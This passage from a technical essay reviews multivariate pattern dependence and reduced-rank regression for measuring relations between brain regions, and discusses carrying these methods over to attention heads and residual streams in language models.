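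Anzellotti and colleagues needed a different score to compare MVPD with functional connectivity, because the two methods predict different things. A predictor of the region's average can reach 100% while ignoring everything else the region does. They therefore translated both predictions back into individual voxels. For MVPD the predicted table is X′PBQᵀ, where Qᵀ spreads each component back over the voxels. For the older method, which they refitted with one run left out, every voxel gets the predicted average. The variance explained in voxel j is then

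v(j) = 1 − SS(actual − predicted) / SS(actual)

where SS is the sum of squares over the left-out run, and the final figure is the average over the target's voxels.

### Faces and voices

In the first experiment, 11 volunteers saw the faces and heard the voices of three well-known Italian politicians over five runs, and pressed a button to show whether each face or voice belonged to a person chosen in advance. The target region, or seed, was a small sphere in the right posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove on the side of the brain that responds to faces. The source region was a sphere of 123 voxels, which the researchers centred on each of 127,821 grey-matter voxels in turn.

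Functional connectivity linked the seed to areas further forward in the same groove and to the matching groove in the left hemisphere. With MVPD, Anzellotti and colleagues also linked it to larger parts of both grooves and to the posterior cingulate, a region deep in the middle of the brain. Functional connectivity, refitted with a run left out, explained at most 5% of the voxels' variance anywhere in the brain. MVPD explained more than 20% in several regions, including both grooves and the posterior cingulate.

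The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which has to give every voxel the same prediction even if some respond several times as strongly as others. In the second experiment, MVPD with a single component already explained more than the average did, so part of the gap comes from letting each voxel have its own weight. The second and third components improved the prediction further, so the extra dimensions also matter.

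In the second experiment, nine volunteers viewed five computer-generated faces from five angles each, over three 12-minute runs, and picked out one target face. The researchers had excluded a tenth for poor performance in a training session the day before. The seed was the right fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. MVPD found relations between the seed and five areas that functional connectivity missed, including the right anterior temporal lobe, which earlier work had linked to recognising whose face it is.

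The link with the anterior temporal lobe may be fragile. When the researchers also removed head movement and the average whole-brain signal from the data, they listed surviving relations with the posterior cingulate, the dorsal visual stream and occipital cortex, but not with the anterior temporal lobe.

Functional connectivity linked the fusiform face area to the amygdala, but MVPD did not. Anzellotti and colleagues suggest that the amygdala's activity may have a less stable relation to the seed's components beyond the first. That would lower the weighted correlation. If the first component has half the weight and a correlation of 0.3, and the others have correlations of zero, the final score is only 0.15. Functional connectivity is also an easier test, since it doesn't require predicting a new run, so the amygdala link could be partly noise. The experiment cannot settle whether the link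 is real.

In the most convincing check, the researchers subtracted each region's average signal at every time point, which removes the signal that functional connectivity relies on, and reran MVPD. The seed region in the first experiment was still significantly related to the posterior cingulate and the left groove, and the seed region in the second to ventral occipital areas. So the patterns hold information about one another that is absent from the averages.

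The fusiform face area's first component was also most strongly related to regions towards the back of the brain that handle early visual processing, while its second and third were most strongly related to regions further forward. Anzellotti and colleagues suggest that the first component carries information about the area's inputs, and the second and third about its outputs. The analysis does not measure the direction of information flow, so this interpretation depends on what is already known about the visual system.

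### Better predictors, or better fitting

Step 3 can also be nonlinear. Anzellotti, Fedorenko and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Transformations of Information Between Brain Regions with fMRI*, replaced the regression with a small neural network with one hidden layer, applied to the top five components of each region. The network predicted left-out runs better than linear regression did in 11 people recognising faces and voices and in 16 people reading stories. The advantage levelled off at about five hidden units. They argue that the gain can't come from the network's greater complexity alone, because extra complexity doesn't improve predictions on new data unless it captures something real.

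That is true, but part of the network's advantage over linear regression may come from having fewer weights to overfit. Even a network with one hidden unit did better, although it compresses the source into a single number while the regression can use all five components. A linear map with the same bottleneck would have been a fairer comparison. They also computed the principal components before splitting the runs, a mild leak that affects both predictors equally.

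They also tested whether the relations between regions reveal what a person is doing. A classifier predicted whether someone was just reading the stories or doing a distracting task while reading. It was 63% accurate with the nonlinear scores and 53% accurate with the linear ones. With 16 people and two tasks each, that is about 20 correct answers out of 32 against 17, which is a slim basis for preferring nonlinear predictors.

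Noise shared between regions can also favour a flexible predictor, because head movement and breathing don't always change the regions' signals in proportion. Poskanzer, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling for Spurious Nonlinear Dependence in Connectivity Analyses*, found that the nonlinear predictor's advantage disappeared after they removed noise from the scans. The 2016 study had also removed noise, estimated from the fluid-filled ventricles, so the two results are not easy to reconcile.

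The software package PyMVPD comes with five example predictors, which Fang and colleagues compared on data from 14 people watching the film *Forrest Gump*. The sources were 80 voxels in the fusiform face area and 80 in a region that responds to scenes, and the target was the rest of the grey matter, 53,539 voxels. A five-layer neural network with extra connections between layers did best, and regression on three principal components did worst. Fang and colleagues conclude that neural networks outperform linear regression, and that different parts of the brain may need different models because their interactions involve different computations.

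However, the networks in the package have no nonlinear step between layers. A chain of linear layers is still linear, and the normalisation between them normally only rescales and shifts its inputs. All five predictors therefore compute linear functions of the same 80 voxels, and the networks have no bottleneck because each hidden layer has 100 units. The differences between the predictors' results must come from how each was fitted, and the ridge regression had a fixed, very small penalty of 0.001. The comparison does show that keeping only three components can discard much of the source's predictive information, but it can't show that brain regions transform information in different ways.

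*Functional coordinates* (Poskanzer and Anzellotti, 2022) uses vision to illustrate a deeper objection to powerful predictors. Given perfect recordings of every neuron in early visual cortex, a flexible enough decoder could recognise an object from any angle, because the rest of the brain does so from the same input. It would not follow that early visual cortex represents objects independently of angle, since the decoder would have computed that representation itself. But purely linear predictors miss real relations. If region B's activity is the square of region A's, and A's varies symmetrically around zero, their correlation is zero although A determines B. Poskanzer and Anzellotti suggest keeping the separate contributions of several simple functions (linear, quadratic and so on), which describes the kind of relation as well as its strength.

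### Predicting one person's brain from another's

*Intersubject MVPD* (Li, Saxe and Anzellotti, 2019) adapted the method to measure noise. It took the source region from one person and the target region from another, after both had watched the same film in separate scanning sessions. The two people don't breathe or move their heads in step, so if predictions within one person are much better than predictions between people, some of the difference is probably noise. By this measure, the best way to clean the data was to remove both the whole-brain average and signals estimated from white matter and fluid, where no relevant nerve activity takes place.

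No signal passes between the brains of two people scanned on different days, so any success at predicting one from the other must come from a common cause, the film they both watched. Li and colleagues computed scores for all pairs among seven regions, four that prefer faces and three that prefer scenes, once within each of 11 people and once between people. The within-person and between-person scores had a correlation of 0.86, and in both sets, regions with the same preference predicted each other best. Most of the pattern that MVPD finds within a single brain therefore also appears between brains, where no signal can pass.

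Face regions predicted one of the scene regions fairly well, but that scene region did not predict them. The same asymmetry appeared between two separate brains as well, so it does not by itself show which region sends signals to which.

### Carrying the method over to a network

Nearly every item in the brain version has a counterpart in a transformer:

| In the brain | In a network |
|---|---|
| Voxel | Neuron, or a direction |
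| Region | Attention head, layer or group of neurons |
| Time point | Token |
| Run | Set of documents that has nothing in common with the other sets |
| Participant | Separately trained copy of the network |
| Sphere around a voxel | None |
| Head movement, breathing | Position in the text, document length, word frequency |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an attention head in layer 5 is related to one in layer 9. They divide 2,000 documents into eight sets of 250 and record both heads' outputs on every token. They then fit the predictor on seven sets and score it on the eighth, repeating until each set has been held out once. Keeping each document within one set prevents information from leaking between training and test data through neighbouring tokens, just as leaving out whole runs prevents leaks through neighbouring scans.

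The published formulas don't subtract the mean before finding the principal components. This does little harm in fMRI, where filtering removes slow shifts in the signal, but units in a neural network often have a large average activation. Without centring, the first component mostly points towards that average. The voxel formula measures variation from zero, so it counts predicting the average as explaining variation. The researcher should therefore subtract each unit's average over the fitting documents.

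Reducing the data to a few components is also less necessary in neural networks. Brain researchers keep three or five components because they have perhaps a thousand noisy time points. An attention head's output often has only 64 or 128 dimensions, and the number of documents is nearly unlimited, so a ridge regression on all the dimensions is feasible and avoids discarding useful low-variance directions.

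The moving sphere has no counterpart in a neural network because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so neurons with adjacent indices are no more related than any others. One can instead test every pair of attention heads, but GPT2-XL has 1,200 heads and so about 1.4 million ordered pairs. A later section covers how to search for modules among them.

If one head's activation rises steadily through a text and another's is highest in the middle, a nonlinear predictor will find a strong relation between them that is due entirely to position. Removing the linear effect of this confound will leave much of the relation in place, so it is safer to subtract each unit's average activation at each position.

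To mirror the experiment with two people, one could train the same architecture twice from different random starting weights and predict a head in one copy from a head in the other on the same texts. No signal passes between the copies, so the score shows how much two heads can have in common only because both networks read the same text. Heads in the same position may do different jobs in the two copies, so one would have to search the second copy for the best match, using data kept apart from the test.

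One can also fit the MVPD predictor separately on different kinds of text, and compare, for example, the matrix B fitted on computer code with the one fitted on news. The score for a pair of heads could be the same on both even if the dependence between them involves different directions in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) compares the way a language model reuses its components to the brain, where the same regions take part in many tasks while the relations between them change.

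### Copying the residual stream

It seems natural to ask how well layer 11 of a transformer predicts layer 12. But the residual stream after layer 12 is the stream after layer 11 plus whatever layer 12 adds, so most of the answer is fixed in advance. Suppose the stream after layer 11 has a variance of 1, and layer 12 adds an update that has a variance of 0.1 and is uncorrelated with it. The new stream then has a variance of 1.1. Someone who simply copies the old stream makes a squared error of 0.1, so

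R² = 1 − 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.91

This predictor has learned nothing about what layer 12 does. If each layer adds an uncorrelated component with a tenth of the current variance, copying still scores about 0.62 across five layers and about 0.39 across ten. A table of scores between all layers would therefore show a smooth block of high values around the diagonal. The block would look like a module of neighbouring layers, but it would only reflect that each layer adds its output to its input.

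If a predictor explains a share s of the update, its score on the whole stream is 1 − (1 − s)/11, so the useful scores all lie between 0.91 and 1. Explaining half of what layer 12 adds raises the score from 0.91 to 0.95, a difference that is easy to overlook in a table.

The target should therefore be the update, which copying the stream does not help predict in this example. The source should also be an update, because the full stream already determines what later layers add. To learn whether layer 5 is related to layer 12, a researcher should predict what layer 12 adds from what layer 5 adds.

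The size of the problem varies between models. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) fitted linear maps between the residual streams of every pair of layers in GPT-2 and BERT, and compared each map with copying the earlier stream unchanged. It used 9,000 Wikipedia sentences for fitting and 3,000 for testing, with one random position from each sentence. The fitted maps did better than copying throughout. In BERT, copying failed completely between most layers, so the stream does not keep its contents in the same form from one layer to the next. A researcher who must predict whole streams should measure the copying score for their own model instead of assuming 0.91.

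The GPT-2 version in this test has 1,600 numbers in its stream, so each predicted number needs 1,600 weights, and 9,000 sentences is not much data for fitting them. By the formula in the previous section, a number whose best possible score is 0.8 would score about 0.76. The loss is larger for weaker relations, and where the best possible score is 0.1, the expected score is about −0.09.

Yom Din and colleagues also replaced the real final stream with the predicted one and compared the resulting next-token predictions with the model's own. At most layers up to the 44th of 48, the fitted map's top choice matched the model's more than 20% better than copying did. From the early layers, it matched 28% to 45% of the time. This test scores a prediction by its effect on the model's output, so predicting variance that the output doesn't depend on doesn't raise the score.

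### A few loud directions

The pooled R² gives more weight to high-variance directions, just as it does to high-variance units. If one of a component's 1,000 directions has a variance of 9,000 and each of the others has a variance of 1, a predictor that captures only the high-variance direction has a pooled R² of 0.90. Trained transformers often have a few such directions in the residual stream, and two components that both read from it will predict each other well, regardless of what else they compute.

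MVPD makes this worse because its first step keeps the directions with the most variance. With three components kept, the large direction in this example gets more than 99.9% of the variance weight, so the final correlation is essentially between two scalar variables. That is close to what functional connectivity measures, and it defeats the purpose of using patterns.

Scoring each unit separately and averaging, as Yom Din and colleagues did, stops a single unit from dominating, but a direction spread over many units can still dominate. Suppose every unit's activation is the sum of a common signal with variance 9 and a part specific to that unit with variance 1. A predictor given only the common signal explains 90% of every unit's variance. fMRI data contain a similar whole-brain signal, which is why many studies subtract it.

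Rescaling all directions to equal variance before fitting makes a direction with a millionth of the variance count as much as the largest, so the score may mostly measure irrelevant detail. Reporting the score separately for each principal component of the target is more informative. The researcher can also remove the top component or two, found on the fitting documents, from both source and target and repeat the procedure. Anzellotti and colleagues did the equivalent when they removed the average signal and found that relations remained. If a relation between two heads disappears after this step, it is still real, but it consists of one or two numbers that many other heads probably also respond to.

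### Has anyone done this in a language model?

No published study seems to have run the full MVPD protocol between components of a language model, though a short search could have missed one. The closest studies either measure similarity without prediction or make predictions without testing them on held-out data.

*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) applies the standard method for building functional brain networks to attention heads instead of brain regions. It scores each pair of heads by how strongly the best-matching directions of their activations correlate, links the pairs that score above a threshold, and studies the shape of the resulting graph. The measure uses activation patterns, but it is the same in both directions and makes no prediction that can be tested on new text.

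*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer. An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query and a key, which determine how much tokens attend to one another, and a value, the content the head passes on. The study fitted linear regressions from the keys, queries or values of one head to those of another in several models, on about 30,000 tokens from 150 web texts. In Llama-3.1 8B, a single head predicted another's keys with a median R² of 0.57, and the five best predictors together reached an average of 0.76. An untrained copy of the model averaged below 0.05. The paper gives the share of pairs with R² above 0.5 as 75% in one place and roughly half in another.

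The study does not describe a held-out split, but overfitting seems to add little to the scores. Each key has 128 numbers, so even five source heads supply only 640 inputs against 30,000 tokens, and scores in the untrained model are near zero. However, the tokens come from only 150 texts, and the five best heads were chosen by their scores on the same data, so 0.76 is probably somewhat too high for new documents.

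The paper's explanation for the scores is more doubtful. All the heads in a layer compute their keys from the same residual stream, and the paper argues that one head's keys can linearly predict another's only if the two heads read overlapping sets of directions. The overlap between the heads' key weights does grow during training. But the argument requires the prediction to hold for every possible stream. If two directions of the stream always have the same value on real text, and one head reads the first while another reads the second, each head predicts the other perfectly even though they read no direction in common. A few high-variance directions in the stream would have a similar effect, so some of the 0.57 may come from the text and the stream rather than from the heads learning to do similar things. The paper's proof that untrained heads can't predict each other doesn't cover this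 case, because it assumes that the stream varies equally in all directions.

The study also used the fitted maps to save memory, storing the keys and values of only some heads and rebuilding the rest. At half the memory, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 4.5 percentage points for Falcon3-10B, 5.5 for Qwen3-32B and 9.9 for Llama-3.1 8B. Rebuilding keys did much less damage than rebuilding values.

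## Reduced-rank regression and the communication subspace

Reduced-rank regression (RRR) is linear regression in which the source can predict the target only through a small number of directions, r, called the rank. It keeps the directions that best predict the target, whereas multivariate pattern dependence keeps those that vary most. Statisticians had developed RRR by the 1970s, and neuroscientists now use it to estimate how many directions of activity in one brain region are needed to predict activity in another.

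### The estimator

Let X be the source's activations on the fitting set, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the target. Both have their column averages subtracted. An unrestricted linear predictor uses a weight matrix W to predict Y as XW. Reduced-rank regression (RRR) requires W = UVᵀ, where U has one row per source unit, V has one row per target unit, and both have r columns. The prediction for each input therefore depends on only r numbers computed from the source's activations. With 111 source units and 37 target units, an unrestricted W has 4,107 free weights, while a rank-two W has 292.

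Wu and Pillow give the solution in three steps.

1. Fit the unrestricted predictor by least squares: Ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.
2. Find the principal components of its predictions XŴ, and store the top r as the columns of V.
3. Project the weights onto those components: W_RRR = ŴVVᵀ.

The r columns of ŴV are the source directions that carry the prediction. Neuroscientists call the space they span the communication subspace.

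It may seem odd to run principal components on the predictions, but this follows from how the squared error splits:

‖Y − XUVᵀ‖² = ‖Y − XŴ‖² + ‖XŴ − XUVᵀ‖²

The cross term is zero because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every linear combination of the source units, and both sets of predictions are such combinations. U and V appear only in the last term, so the best rank-r predictor is the one with predictions closest to the unrestricted ones. Principal components give the closest r-dimensional approximation to any table of numbers.

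The method also works with a ridge penalty κ, in which case Ŵ becomes the ridge weights. Wu and Pillow's main text leaves the other steps unchanged, so step 2 takes the top eigenvectors of ŴᵀXᵀXŴ. The derivation in their appendix instead gives the top eigenvectors of Ŵᵀ(XᵀX + κI)Ŵ, where I is the identity matrix. The two versions are close when κ is small, but only the appendix version minimises the penalised error exactly.

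### A private direction

Suppose a source has three units with activations a, b and c, and four target units compute

a − b, b − c, a − c and a + b − 2c.

The third of these is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first plus twice the second. The first two therefore determine all four, and the map has rank two. If a, b and c all rise by the same amount, no target unit changes, so activity along that direction is private to the source.

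None of the three units is private here, since each affects the target. Byron Yu, one of the neuroscientists who introduced the communication subspace, said in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) that the idea is "all about how the weights of the connections are configured", whether or not every neuron connects to the other area.

Now suppose the source's activity has a variance of 100 along the private direction and 1 along each of the two others. The three units then have a correlation of 0.97 with one another, and their average is uncorrelated with every target unit, so functional connectivity would be zero. The source's first principal component is the private direction, so a regression on that component also explains none of the target's variance. RRR explains 75% of that variance at rank one, using the combination a +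 b − 2c, and all of it at rank two.

The rank RRR finds also depends on the inputs. If a happens to equal b on every input, the first target unit is constant, the other three are all multiples of b − c, and the observed rank is one. The regression also can't be used to tell whether a or b is responsible.

### Three methods that choose differently

RRR resembles three other methods for finding a low-dimensional relation. Principal components regression keeps the source directions with the most variance and regresses the target on those. A second method fits Ŵ and keeps only its r largest singular values, which gives the closest rank-r approximation to the weights. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a combination of source units and a combination of target units with the highest possible correlation, regardless of how much variance either has.

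An example with four independent source units, each feeding one target unit, separates them. Each target unit also has some noise of its own.

| Pair | Source variance | Weight | Target variance due to source | Noise variance | Method that picks this pair first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | Principal components regression |
| B | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 | Truncating the weights |
| C | 16 | 1 | 16 | 16 | RRR |
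| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | CCA |

The target's total variance is 55. At rank one, RRR explains 29% of it, truncating the weights explains 16%, and the other two methods explain about 2% each. Truncation explains less than RRR because the variance a channel passes on is its squared weight times the variance of its input, and truncation ignores the input variance. Wu and Pillow show that the two methods agree when the source varies equally in all directions, but real activations almost never vary this way.

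CCA's choice is correct if the question is whether any exact relation exists, since only pair D has a perfect correlation. Wu and Pillow also note that CCA and RRR give the same answer once the target has been whitened, meaning rescaled so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A source direction with large but irrelevant variance, like the one in pair A, therefore doesn't mislead RRR, but a target direction with large variance can dominate RRR at rank one, as it dominates the pooled R².

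### V1, V2 and a second V1 population

V1 and V2 are densely connected areas of the visual cortex. In *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) asked whether V2's activity is related to all of the variation in V1's activity or only to part of it. The figures here come from Semedo's doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain* (2018), which describes the same work at greater length.

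The team recorded spikes from both areas at once in anaesthetised macaque monkeys shown striped patterns at eight orientations. They counted each neuron's spikes in 100-millisecond bins, with ten bins per trial and 400 trials per orientation. Five recording sessions with eight orientations each gave 40 data sets of 4,000 time points.

They then subtracted each neuron's average response to that orientation at that moment in the trial, because both areas respond to the stripes and would otherwise predict each other through the stimulus alone. The subtraction leaves the fluctuation from one trial to the next while the stripes stay the same. When the team shuffled the trials, V1 no longer predicted V2, so the relation they measured did not come from the shared time course of a trial.

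The best part of the design is the comparison between V2 and a matched group of V1 neurons. The number of directions that RRR finds depends on how many neurons and trials there are, so finding two directions means little by itself. The team therefore set aside some V1 neurons as a second target, matched to the V2 group in size and firing rates. The remaining 64 to 135 V1 neurons were the source for both targets, which had 15 to 31 neurons each.

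The source explained similar shares of the variance in the two targets, 15.2% in V2 and 12.9% in the second V1 group. These scores are low, but neurons fire partly at random, and the electrodes miss most of a target neuron's inputs. In Semedo's simulations, either problem alone limited the score to roughly this level.

Prediction required 2.2 directions on average for V2, compared with 3.5 for the second V1 group. Restricting the rank barely lowered the score for V2, which was 0.150 with RRR and 0.152 with the full regression.

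Semedo used factor analysis to estimate how many shared fluctuations each group of neurons had, and found 5.0 in V2 and 3.7 in the second V1 group. By this measure V2's activity was more complex, which argues against the explanation that there was simply less to predict in V2. The result also didn't depend on a few very predictable neurons, because the average number of predictive dimensions was still 2.2 after the three best-predicted V2 neurons were removed.

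Another objection is that only some V1 neurons send fibres to V2, which might reduce the number of dimensions relating the two areas' activity without any special arrangement of weights. Semedo simulated 10,000 source neurons, 95% of which had no connection to the 30 target neurons, and recorded 100 of the source neurons. RRR found about 16 directions, almost the same as when every source neuron had a connection. Unconnected neurons still helped the prediction because their activity varied together with that of connected ones. The estimate fell to 4.6 only when the simulated weights had a rank of five.

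The V1 directions that predict V2 were also not the ones with the largest shared fluctuations. Semedo et al. tried predicting from only the largest shared fluctuations in the source group. These predicted the second V1 group nearly as well as the same number of RRR directions did, but matching RRR for V2 almost always took more of them. When Semedo et al. removed all the V2-predicting directions from the source activity, what remained could not predict V2 but kept 31% of the source's original ability to predict the second V1 group. So V1 neurons share some fluctuations with one another that are unrelated to the recorded V2 neurons.

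Semedo and colleagues propose that a communication subspace could help route signals. An area could send different information to two others if each responds to different directions of the sending area's activity, and it could change what it sends by shifting its activity into or out of the relevant subspace. The recordings fit this idea but do not test it, because the experiments did not change V1's activity and measure the effect on V2.

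Two results in the thesis also suggest that "communication" is too strong a word. When the V1 and V2 neurons responded to different parts of the visual field, usually only one predictive direction remained, and it matched V1's largest fluctuation. These groups probably have few direct connections, so the prediction more likely reflects a fluctuation shared across much of the visual cortex. Late in the stimulus period, V2's activity also tended to lead V1's, so some of the activity that RRR attributes to V1 may have come from V2. Wu and Pillow call the term "communication subspace" misleading for this reason, and add that input from a third region could produce the same result.

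### How many dimensions?

Wu and Pillow re-analysed one of the V1–V2 recordings, with 111 V1 and 37 V2 neurons. In tenfold cross-validation, ordinary RRR predicted best at rank 4. With a ridge penalty it predicted better at every rank, and kept improving up to rank 7. Both fits used the same data, so ordinary RRR missed at least three of the seven directions only because its estimate was too noisy to use them.

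The estimated rank also depends on the rule for choosing it. Wu and Pillow took the rank with the highest score, while Semedo took the smallest rank whose score was within one standard error of the highest. Suppose the scores at ranks 1 to 5 are 0.100, 0.130, 0.138, 0.140 and 0.139, with a standard error of 0.005. The highest score is at rank 4, but Semedo's rule gives rank 3. Semedo's rule is more stable, because the peak of a nearly flat curve moves with the split of the data, but it never gives a higher rank than Wu and Pillow's. It also gives lower ranks when data is scarce, because the standard error is larger.

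The figure of 7 has a flaw, because Wu and Pillow chose the penalty that gave the lowest test error. An inner split would have avoided this circularity. Choosing one number on the test data probably inflates the score only slightly, and theory predicts the advantage of ridge over ordinary RRR, but the exact peak is less trustworthy.

The amount of data has an even larger effect. When Semedo used only 100 trials per data set, RRR found about one direction each for V2 and the second V1 group, so the difference between them vanished. The difference grew steadily as trials were added. In the simulation with 10,000 source neurons, the true rank was 30 and RRR recovered about half of that.

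Pooling the eight orientations also raised the number of directions, to 5.2 for V2 and 9.7 for the second V1 group. Wu and Pillow warn that a relation can be low-dimensional for each stimulus but high-dimensional over all of them, and the increase here is a mild example. The subspaces were still fairly similar across stimuli. Directions found with one orientation kept about 75% of their predictive power for stripes at right angles to it.

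I would therefore treat an estimated rank as the number of directions that a given amount of data and a given estimator can support, so it is not safe to conclude that V1 and V2 interact through two dimensions. It is much safer to conclude that V2 depends on fewer V1 directions than a matched group of V1 neurons does, because the same limits apply to both targets. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* presents a theoretical model of the visual system that reproduces this ordering. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because Wu and Pillow did not report a ridge analysis of a second V1 group, and the ridge penalty would probably raise that group's estimated rank too.

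Artificial networks have the opposite problem. With no noise and almost unlimited inputs, even a direction that adds 0.0001 to the score may add it reliably. The best rank could then be close to the maximum for nearly every pair of components. The whole curve of score against rank is more useful, or a measure that gives weak directions less weight. Wu and Pillow suggest the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

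where λᵢ is the variance of the predictions along their i-th principal component. In the example with three source units, the predictions have variances of 9 and 3, so PR = 144/90 = 1.6. The rank is two, but the second direction counts for only a little over half.

### Strength and alignment

Two relations can have the same rank and differ greatly in strength. Wu and Pillow define the communication fraction as the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the target:

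CF = Tr(WᵀΣ_X W) / Tr(Σ_Y)

Here Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices of source and target, and Tr sums the variances on the diagonal. On the fitting data and without a penalty, CF equals R², so it is too high whenever the regression overfits. Computing CF on new data does not solve this, because CF measures how much the predictions vary, not whether they are right. In the earlier example of 500 unrelated source units and 1,000 fitting inputs, CF on new inputs is about 1 while the held-out R² is about −1. Researchers who report CF should therefore include the held-out R².

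The input alignment index measures whether the communication subspace coincides with the source's largest fluctuations:

α = (raw − min) / (max − min)

The raw value is Tr(WᵀΣ_X W), the variance of the predictions. The maximum is what this variance would be if someone rotated the weights so that the strongest weight direction met the source's largest principal component, the next strongest met the next largest, and so on. The minimum pairs the strongest weight directions with the smallest components instead. If λᵢ is now the i-th largest singular value of W, σᵢ² is the variance of the i-th source component, and there are m source units, then

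max = Σᵢ λᵢ² σᵢ² and min = Σᵢ λᵢ² σ²₍ₘ₊₁₋ᵢ₎

with both sums running from 1 to r.

In the three-unit example, the squared singular values are 9 and 3, and the source variances are 100, 1 and 1. The raw value is 9 + 3 = 12, the maximum is 900 + 3 = 903, and the minimum is 12, so α = 0. The source varies most along the private direction, which has no effect on the target. If the private direction had a variance of 0.1 instead of 100, the raw value and the maximum would both be 12 and the minimum 3.9, so α would be 1. The weights are the same in both cases, so the change in α comes only from the source's activity.

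The index needs good estimates of the weights. Least-squares errors along directions in which the source hardly varies can make a subspace look less aligned than it is, while a ridge penalty shrinks the weights and pushes the index the other way. Semedo's evidence that V2 does not follow V1's largest fluctuations avoids this problem because it comes from comparing held-out predictions rather than from the index.

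### Subspaces read from a network's weights

When one component of an artificial network feeds directly into another, we can find the private directions from the weights, without regression. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and the matrix that produces a head's values maps them to 64. At least 704 independent directions therefore have no effect on those values. The weights alone don't determine how many of the other 64 directions the model uses on real text, because that also depends on the activations, as in the case where a always equals b.

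Most work on such subspaces in neural networks has started from the weights. Poggi, Mihalas and Mastrovito (2024), in *Communication Subspaces Align with Training in ANNs*, applied this idea from neuroscience to ResNet-50, a 50-layer image-recognition network. They measured the angles between the subspace of a layer's activations and the subspace of the weights, before and after training. A small angle means that activity mostly lies in directions that the weights respond to. Training brought activations and weights into closer alignment, though less so in deeper layers. It also aligned the weights of pairs of layers throughout the network, including pairs joined by skip connections, which carry activations past some layers.

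Poggi and colleagues conclude that such alignment is essential for deep networks to work properly, but their comparison does not establish this because training changes many things at once. Showing that it is essential would require disrupting the alignment and finding that accuracy falls. The study also measures geometry rather than prediction, so it has no held-out score to compare with the V1–V2 results.

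Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) examined the weights of GPT-2 small in *Talking Heads*, starting with attention heads that earlier researchers had shown to work together. These heads help the model complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". "Mover" heads copy a name to the output, and "inhibition" heads in earlier layers make the mover heads pay less attention to the repeated name, "John".

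An existing measure, the composition score, estimates how strongly one head's output feeds into another from their weight matrices:

CS = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

W₁ describes what the earlier head writes to the residual stream, W₂ describes what the later head reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. On whole heads the score was mostly noise, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 pieces, each of which writes along a single direction, and this made the signal clear. One piece of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces when paired with the mover head. A head that detects repeated words was connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two of its pieces. The channels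 they found had one or two dimensions, but they found none for connections through a later head's keys.

For a single piece, the piece's size cancels out of the formula, so the score measures how strongly the later head responds to a direction but not how much the earlier head writes there. All methods that use only weights have this gap, and Merullo and colleagues filled it with interventions. Deleting the best-scoring piece of one inhibition head usually cut the movers' preference for the right name by 7% to 14%, although it had little effect for one of the four heads. They also replaced a head's output with a chosen amount of a single direction. Scaling that direction one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. Random heads and other pieces did not have this effect.

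This is better evidence of a signal than any prediction score, because the researchers changed the source and saw the target respond. But it is narrower, because the heads came from a circuit that others had already worked out on one kind of sentence, and a channel between two heads is easier to find when you already know it exists.

### Held-out regression from language models to brains

Reduced-rank regression itself has been applied to language models in brain research. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used ridge RRR to predict people's brain responses to speech from the activations of several language models. They tested it on held-out stretches of a podcast or film, or on held-out stories. Unlike the two weight-based studies, this study tests held-out prediction, but it predicts brain responses rather than activations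 in another part of the network.

They defined the "saturation rank" as the smallest rank at which the scores for poorly, moderately and well-predicted recording sites had all reached 99% of their maximum. RRR needed only 1% to 3% of the model's dimensions (an average of 20 on the podcast data), while principal components of the activations usually needed hundreds. So the directions in a language model's activations that predict the brain are not the ones with the most variance. This parallels the V1–V2 result. Directions learned from some participants also worked for a held-out participant when only the final mapping to that person's brain was refitted. They transferred less well between data sets.

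The small rank probably reflects the recordings at least as much as the models. The podcast lasts 30 minutes, brain signals are noisy, and in Semedo's results the estimated rank falls quickly when data is short. Paris and Finn also included a GPT-2 with random weights and describe the low rank as consistent across models, so training does not seem necessary for it. A rank of 20 is better read as the number of directions that can be estimated from these recordings than as a measure of how much a language model and a brain have in common.

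A version of the V1–V2 comparison would be easy to run within one network. A researcher could use half the neurons of layer 7 to predict two equally large targets, the other half of layer 7 and a group of layer 8 neurons matched for variance. The fitting, penalty and documents would be the same for both. If predicting layer 8 took far fewer directions to reach a similar score, the relation between the layers would be narrower than the relation within one. Neighbouring neurons in V1 can signal to each other, but the two halves of layer 7 cannot, so the comparison within a layer would show how many directions a common cause alone can produce.

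## What a prediction score says about shared information and shared representations

A predictor's loss measures an amount of information that depends on the predictor as well as on the two components, so it does not by itself give their mutual information. The commenter who proposed predicting one set of neurons from another hoped to calculate mutual information from the errors. But mutual information is nearly the same for any two large components of an ordinary network, so it would be of little use even if someone could measure it exactly.

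### From log loss to bits

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing the source's activations reduces uncertainty about the target's. For a source S and a target T,

I(S;T) = E[log₂ (p(t|s) / p(t))] = h(T) − h(T|S)

Here p(t) is the probability that the target takes the value t, p(t|s) is that probability given that the source has the value s, and E is an average over inputs. The entropy h(T) is the initial uncertainty about the target, and h(T|S) is the uncertainty that remains once the source is known. If the target is a unit that is on for half of all inputs, and the source contains a copy of it, they share 1 bit. Mutual information is zero only when source and target are independent, and swapping the two does not change it.

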